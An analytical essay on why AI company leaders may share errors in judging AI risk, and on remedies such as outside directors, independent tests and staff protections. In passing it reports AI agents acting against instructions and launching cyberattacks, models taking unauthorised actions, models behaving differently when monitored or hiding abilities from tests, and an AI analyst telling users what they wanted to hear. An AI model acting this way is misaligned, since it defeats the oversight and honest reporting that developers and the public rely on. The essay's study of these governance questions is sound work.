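Someone can sincerely fear a technology and still build it. Suppose a pause would cost a company a tenth of its value, while continuing risks a disaster that would wipe the company out. A leader who considers only money will continue if the chance of disaster seems lower than 10%, so leaders who put it at 1%, 5% and 9% all make the same choice. If a rival would create the same danger anyway, a pause prevents nothing, and even a leader who puts the chance at 25% will continue. In 2025, Amodei put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

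These leaders make the same decision despite very different estimates of the danger, so their decision isn't evidence that they have misjudged it together. If they share an error, it is more likely the assumption that a rival would create the same danger anyway.

The example also leaves out everyone outside the company. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company's finances. A company that followed only its financial interests would therefore accept a significant risk of extinction for more revenue, and might do so even if virtually every employee would prefer that it didn't.

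Incentives can change beliefs as well as decisions. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Bengio was a university professor, so pride in one's work can evidently have this effect even when no shares are at stake.

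But money alone would give leaders a reason to sound calm, and many of them don't. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, VandeHei and Allen report. Senior staff presumably also own more shares than junior staff. Some people dismissed Anthropic's warnings as marketing, since calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. That explanation fits Jacob Coxon less well. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that month with a public warning, two months before his shares would have vested, he told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026).

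### Who leaves and who stays

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said that others stayed in their jobs out of a kind of fatalism, because they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

David Robinson left OpenAI in early October after three and a half years. He had led the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, which he said "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted standards more like those of the nuclear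 industry. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and it had recently delayed a model over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

Days later, on October 8, Bengio called on staff who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that those who stay have far more information and resources to do good with. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he runs LawZero, a non-profit developer that wants to recruit such people.

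Departures can leave a group whose members think more alike and err in the same direction, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 senior staff estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Twenty say 40%, sixty say 10% and twenty say 1%, which averages about 14%. If the twenty most worried people leave, the average falls to about 8% and nobody says more than 10%. If the original average was right, all 80 who remain underestimate the danger.

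Some of the most worried people stayed, so the real departures don't fit this example neatly. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but still leads alignment research at Anthropic. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but apparently not about whether to keep working there. Departures like Coxon's may therefore leave a company with varied estimates of the risk but fewer people who think it should not take that risk at all.

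A handful of resignations can hardly change average opinion among Anthropic's 3,000 or so employees, but they matter more in small groups. Tech Brew (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dissolved a seven-person team meant to keep the company's work true to its founding mission. OpenAI had already disbanded two other safety teams in 2024, according to The Next Web. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people there who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. If he was right, some of those who stayed may have agreed less than they appeared to.

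People also move in the other direction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation while warning that "most people could die". Those who leave can still influence the companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, and writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Recruits like Benton give an evaluator such as METR knowledge it could not easily get elsewhere, but they learned to judge models at the companies they now check.

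### Leaders who worry more than their staff

Marks's remark about seniority suggests that leaders are more worried than their staff, the opposite of what one would expect if companies simply filtered out worried people. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", although Altman has spoken publicly of AI escaping human control. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, a fifth of Amodei's figure, though the questions differed.

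More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, a small share of those companies' staff, signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI progress. Employees who didn't sign may have been unconcerned, afraid for their jobs or unaware of the letter, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how concerned employees were.

One explanation is that the top jobs attract people who expect AI to be enormously powerful, since that belief gives them reason both to fear the technology and to want to be in charge of it. This selection would make leaders alike in how much they expect of AI. A varied set of newcomers who didn't share that expectation might worry less about AI and also be in less of a hurry to develop it.

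### The same evidence

Executives at different companies read many of the same papers, run similar tests and hear from the same few evaluators. When that evidence is misleading, adding executives doesn't help, just as adding jurors doesn't help in Dietrich and List's model.

Shared evidence can produce agreement among people with different interests. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted against instructions and launched cyberattacks, and that the companies had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). By his account, Altman and Amodei gave very similar speeches at the same meeting. Bengio answers to no shareholders and rejects the argument that American companies must race, so commercial incentives probably don't explain why he agrees with them about the danger. The year's accidents, which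 all three men had followed, are a simpler explanation.

Bengio's views are not fully independent evidence, though. He addressed his October letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and some of what he and the companies' leaders have in common may come from that shared training.

This agreement is also desirable, because it rests on accidents that really happened. Shared evidence does harm when it is reassuring and wrong. AISI had a similar accident with a hacking test, which suggests that shared testing methods can be at fault even when the people and their incentives differ.

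### AI tools that make the same mistakes

Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If leaders also use AI to summarise research, analyse test results and forecast progress, they can repeat its mistakes. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) warns that users can unknowingly adopt choices built into such tools, including which sources to consult and how to rank the results.

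Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

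Comparing the models with random choice makes their agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of all mistakes went to the most tempting option and the rest were split evenly among the other wrong options, two models with nothing else in common would match 59% of the time. People might be drawn to the same wrong answers too. So the 60% figure shows that models fail alike, but not that their makers' shared data or methods are the reason.

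On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer raised a pair's matching rate by only about two percentage points. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched others about five points more often. The most accurate models therefore tend to make the most similar mistakes, even when different companies built them, and frontier companies presumably use those models.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. A company that used one AI model to check another's safety could miss a flaw for the same reason.

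*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how far unanimity can be trusted. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent models would have done that less than once. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

Forecasting is closer to what executives do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models together about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because even good forecasters share errors when an outcome is unpredictable. If they all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, they all miss by the same amount.

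Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved towards the answers the models would have given, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one measured, so it can't rule out some influence. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and much more accurate than the models, so a busy executive might defer to the models more than they did.

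There is good evidence against shared AI tools as the explanation. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two AI agents data that 73 human teams had already analysed, on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Neither agent settled on one standard approach over 20 runs each. OpenAI's Codex used methods about as varied as the human teams', and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses.

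The weakness was in how Claude Code interpreted its results. When the researchers told it to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, while the underlying estimates barely changed. An executive who wanted to hear that a model was safe might similarly get that answer from an AI analyst. Several companies could then reach the same wrong conclusion because their leaders wanted the same thing, even if their tools shared no analytical error.

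### What disagreement among AI advisers would look like

In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) ask how often someone who consults several AI advisers will see them split, with at least two on each side. They use mathematics and simulations but no data from real models.

Splits turn out to be normal even in an excellent panel. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet the panel splits 61% of the time. In the simulations, correlated advisers split less often, and they can also be unanimously wrong more often than independent ones. An executive who consulted 20 such advisers on many hard questions and almost never saw a split would have reason to suspect that they were not independent. (If the questions were easy, agreement would be no surprise.)

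*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the related point that real models' correct answers naturally converge, so one has to look at their mistakes to find dependence.

Shared AI tools can't explain agreement that is older than the tools. For example, four of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, signed a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025). If AI tools are now making leaders more alike, the leaders' errors should have become more correlated since about 2025, most of all on questions they hand to AI.

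### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so comparing the two companies is a rough test of whether a shared past determines people's judgment. Their choices have sometimes differed, as when Anthropic's founders developed their own safety methods, such as Constitutional AI. But Nolan reports that when models from both companies took unauthorised actions in 2026, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated.

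Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks OpenAI's staff have not taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe no rival would be as responsible, so they had better build advanced AI first. Yet he concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly". He is only one witness, but if incentives were the main cause, we would expect people with different beliefs to act similarly.

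The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The same founders were still in charge, so a change of leaders can't explain the change of policy, but tougher competition might. The founders may also have concluded from experience that a company achieves little by stopping alone, which would be a response to evidence. The two companies' remaining differences suggest that competition leaves leaders some freedom, and that it still matters who they are.

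### American and Chinese companies

Leaders of American AI companies and leaders of Chinese ones mostly grew up in different countries, studied at different universities and answer to different governments, but they build large language models in broadly the same way. Evidently, companies can take the same technical path without their leaders sharing a background. Published research and the visible success of earlier models would be enough to explain this, and so would imitation. The models' mistakes also overlap. The nine judges included one model from Alibaba and one from DeepSeek, and the average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.39.

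Leaders differ more in what they say about risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that DeepSeek's leadership did not discuss extreme risks, while Google DeepMind's regularly did. Nationality is only one possible reason for this difference. Beijing had told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so its silence is weak evidence of what its leaders think. And the leaders of Google, DeepMind's American parent company, did not discuss extreme risks either.

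Changes over time may help to separate the causes. If Eric Xu of Huawei is right that the two countries' developers disagree because they have seen different evidence, Chinese leaders should become more worried as their models improve, even if the same people remain in charge. If they disagree because of incentives or politics, better models alone should change little. Researchers would need to ask the leaders in private, because a Chinese executive who had become worried might not be free to say so publicly.

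## What would make their judgments more independent?

Suppose five insiders at an AI company estimate how many months a safety problem will take to fix. They are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the five are worth 1.47 independent judges. A sixth insider like them would raise that to only 1.50, but an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.47.

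The outsider doesn't have to be very accurate. If the group weights every estimate optimally, an unbiased, independent outsider whose error variance is v times an insider's adds 1/v to the effective number. The sixth insider adds only 1/34, so an outsider with 34 times an insider's error variance, or a typical error nearly six times as large, would add just as much.

Real groups can't set weights this well. The very inaccurate outsider should get only about 2% of the total weight, and working that out requires knowing how accurate everyone is and how correlated their errors are. AI leaders seldom find out whether they were right, so there is little past data to calculate from. Boards also normally give each director one vote, which changes the effective number:

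| Who joins the five insiders | Best possible weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| A sixth insider | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| An equally accurate outsider, independent of the insiders | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| An equally accurate outsider, correlation of 0.3 with each insider | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| An independent outsider with 34 times the error variance | 1.50 | 0.71 |

With equal weights, adding the very inaccurate outsider makes the group less accurate than one insider alone. Adding an independent outsider is better than adding a sixth insider only if the outsider's typical error is less than about 2.6 times an insider's. Recruiting evaluators from the same circles helps less. In the table, a correlation of 0.3 with the insiders removes nearly two-thirds of what an equally accurate independent outsider would add, even with the best weights.

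### Writing judgments down before talking

The easiest remedy is to have everyone write down their judgment privately before the discussion starts. Suppose a chief executive and four colleagues are each right 70% of the time about whether a model is safe. If they write down their answers independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the chief executive speaks first and each colleague then adopts that answer half the time, the majority is right only 73% of the time.

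A group's first impressions tend to last. In the American juries that Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel studied in the 1960s, the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. That may be mostly because the evidence supported it. But in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, and that one open challenge frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. Written answers can reveal disagreement in a group that seemed unanimous.

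*Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) tested how much initial disagreement helps in a hidden-profile experiment, where 135 groups of three had to pool their facts to find the best of four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started in disagreement found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. This is good evidence that disagreement makes people pool what they know, but only indirect evidence for written records, because the experiment varied people's preferences, not whether they wrote them down.

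The group should still talk afterwards, since discussion can correct individual mistakes. But executives may resist keeping records, because a note in which a director put the chance of a serious accident at 20% would be awkward in a lawsuit if the accident happened. An independent body could hold the records, but directors might still answer less candidly if they thought a court could obtain them.

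### Real dissent and devil's advocates

A group that seems to agree can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the majority regardless of their own view. Nemeth's experiments suggest that this works less well than real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant saw three other people's arguments about how much compensation to award in a case. The experimenters had prepared all the arguments. Two of the others always shared the participant's preference for a low award, while the third either agreed or argued for a high one.

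In one experiment, some participants believed that a dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that a real dissenter improved the number and quality of people's solutions more than a devil's advocate did, whatever participants were told about the advocate's own opinion. They told some participants that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate did not, and left the opinion unknown for the rest, to test whether people discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what that person really thinks. Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue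 with someone who is only playing a part.

Another experiment, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, gave a similar result. Real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred.

Devil's advocates may still be useful when nobody disagrees. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared devil's advocates with *dialectical inquiry*, in which a group debates a plan against an opposing plan. Across 25 groups, those with devil's advocates produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. However, the experiment compared the two methods only with each other, so it doesn't show that either is better than ordinary discussion.

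Nemeth measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they judged a risk correctly. AI executives also know one another far better than strangers in an experiment do. Still, her results suggest that a board could combine two remedies by collecting written judgments on a release, then asking the most worried member to present the case against it. The board would need a devil's advocate only if nobody was worried.

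### Outsiders on the board

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a separate body choose some or all of their directors. Whether this makes decisions more independent depends on who the directors are and what happens when they disagree with management.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 there were four of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

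- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a think tank on national security
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Chris Stubbs, the Harvard astrophysicist

None of the trustees made a career in AI, so they probably share fewer errors with Anthropic's founders than another AI researcher would. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so he has seen firsthand how experts can misjudge a danger together. But the trustees may find it harder to tell when a technical claim about safety is wrong. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

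The trustees are not entirely separate from the company. They choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, as the company explained when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. Trustees who know such jobs are available have a reason not to annoy management, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company.

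An empty seat can matter as much as a badly chosen director. The trust's directors gained a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined and lost it when Jay Kreps resigned in May. In October they held three of the six filled seats. Under the rules before Anthropic's stock market listing, the chief executive broke ties, loops notes. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided any vote that split the trust's directors from the other three, unless he had a conflict of interest.

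Management can also contest the trust's decisions about one of its four directors. If the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the matter to a vote of employees, TechCrunch reported in October. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so an executive can help challenge a director whose job is to check executives. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. But the employees might not side with the founders, since some are very worried about AI.

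The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. But when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so having two boards added little independence. The Foundation also owned about 26% of the company in March 2026, so it loses money if a delay lowers OpenAI's value, a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have.

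The Foundation has since added Christiano to its board. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which suggests that the companies look for alignment experts in a small pool.

OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed that a board with the legal power to act can still be unable to make its decision last. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The dispute was about trust in Altman, whom the board accused of not being "consistently candid", so it doesn't directly test whether a board could stop an unsafe model. But employees and investors would also lose money if a board stopped a profitable model.

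In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says she thinks the real test for Anthropic will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also describes Silicon Valley as an echo chamber whose members really believe their work is good for humanity. If she is right, directors from outside Silicon Valley could help even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

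### Tests by several countries

A board that reads only a company's own test results will share any mistake in them, but a government institute that runs a different test may catch it. In 2024 Britain, the United States and eight other members formed an international network of such institutes, which has run joint tests.

Adding institutes helps only if their tests differ. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If three institutes run the same test, they will all miss the ability 20% of the time. If they run three unrelated tests that are equally good, they will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if one model in ten can hide the ability from every test, all three institutes will miss it about 10% of the time, even if they designed their tests separately. Models sometimes behave differently when monitored, so institutes need methods that look for different signs of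 danger, such as studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Institutes that use the same testing method can compare results and notice careless work, but they are more likely to share a blind spot than if each designed its own. They could get both benefits by agreeing on one common test and reserving part of their budgets for tests that no other institute runs.

Extra testers can also cause needless delays. If three institutes each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, their errors are independent, and any of them can block a model, they will block about 14% of safe models. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to vetoes. Running a second round of tests after any flag would reduce the problem but take longer.

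Testers also need access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the results, which voluntary testing doesn't guarantee. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a promise to accept outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals don't, but not as a promise to slow development unilaterally. These evaluators would see more than a board does, but working every day beside the people they assess could lead them to share the company's assumptions. Rotating them between companies would limit this.

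### Protecting staff who report problems

Employees often know about a problem before directors or testers do. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees had revealed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the stock market regulator. Protecting employees from punishment should make them more willing to speak up, although a mistaken judgment about AI is usually harder to recognise than fraud.

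Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

These protections work better against concealment than against shared misjudgment. If everyone at a company believes a model is safe, nobody has anything to report. An employee who puts the risk at 10% when the chief executive puts it at 2% may also have no specific danger to point to. Regular anonymous staff surveys might reveal more about such disagreements than a whistleblower law would.

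Former employees also need to be able to speak freely. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses an attacker could exploit, so letting staff report these to a regulator is safer than expecting them to go to the press.

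### Keeping rival methods alive

When researchers all see the same results, they can all give up on a good idea too soon. Zollman (2007) modeled this in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. In the model, scientists choose between two methods. They know how well the old one works, but they don't know that the new one is slightly better. In each round, every scientist uses the method that seems better to her, then learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

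Only scientists who use the new method produce evidence about it. If a run of unlucky results convinces everyone that it is worse, they all return to the old method and nobody discovers the mistake. This is more likely when everybody sees every result. If ten scientists form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, an unlucky result at first reaches only the scientist who got it and that scientist's two neighbours. The other seven can carry on testing the new method. Zollman found that less connected communities could be more reliable but took longer to agree.

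In later simulations, this advantage was mostly limited to hard problems, where researchers are few, data is scarce and one method is only slightly better than the other. Critics therefore think that reducing communication is poor general advice. Alignment research may be an exception, because there are few frontier companies and little evidence about systems much more capable than people. But secrecy has dangers here, because companies can learn from each other's accidents. OpenAI's accident with a leaky test environment, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed.

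A field can keep several ideas alive without hiding results. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many things help groups solve problems by preserving a variety of solutions while the group moves towards agreement. People's reluctance to change their habits can have this effect, and so can a sparse network, in which each person is connected to only a few others.

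Limiting how often people see one another's answers can also help. In *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, Stafford describes an experiment in which people repeatedly worked on a problem. Those who always saw one another's answers explored too few possibilities, although everyone benefited when one of them found a good answer. People did best when they saw the answers only every third round, because they explored independently in between and could still copy a good solution.

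Funders can preserve variety by paying some teams to pursue unpopular approaches. Suppose five teams are pursuing the favoured method of alignment, which has a 60% chance of working and would have the same chance with four teams. A neglected method would have a 20% chance if one team pursued it. If the two methods' chances are unrelated, moving one team to the neglected method raises the chance that at least one will work from 60% to 68%. Moving the team would be a mistake if the favoured method needed all five.

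Variety also has to end at some point. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that a scientific community can do harm by failing to agree quickly on a successful theory. A funder could therefore protect an unpopular approach for, say, three years, then ask outsiders to judge the results. Companies should still share news of accidents at once so that others can guard against the same dangers.

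### What competitors may agree on

More independent judgment can make it harder for companies to act together, as in the earlier example of a joint slowdown. Companies could overcome this by talking to each other, but American competition law restricts agreements between rivals and also restricts the same person from serving on the boards of rival companies.

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that their case rests largely on the events of September 12, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it within hours. The complaint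 also cites the July letter in which AI employees asked for help to pace development.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". A court may therefore have to decide whether the executives made an agreement or reached the same opinion separately. Researchers who study shared directors face a similar difficulty.

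If there was an agreement, good intentions may not excuse it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe work, but the court rejected that defence. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they want time to make a product safe, not to keep its price up, but a slowdown could also raise prices.

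Amodei had foreseen the problem and used his essay to ask the government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs' lead lawyer says the danger is in leaving safety to private agreements between self-interested companies. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for an exemption.

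In 2015 Congress passed a narrow antitrust waiver that let companies share information about cyber threats but not fix prices. A similar waiver for AI companies could let them share information about accidents, failed safeguards and misleading tests. It would not by itself let them agree on how long to pause. A law could require them all to pause without any agreement between them, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

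A waiver could also make companies' errors more alike if executives used it to compare opinions before making up their minds. A government go-between could reduce that risk by passing on accident reports immediately but collecting each company's written judgment of the danger before showing that company the others' judgments.
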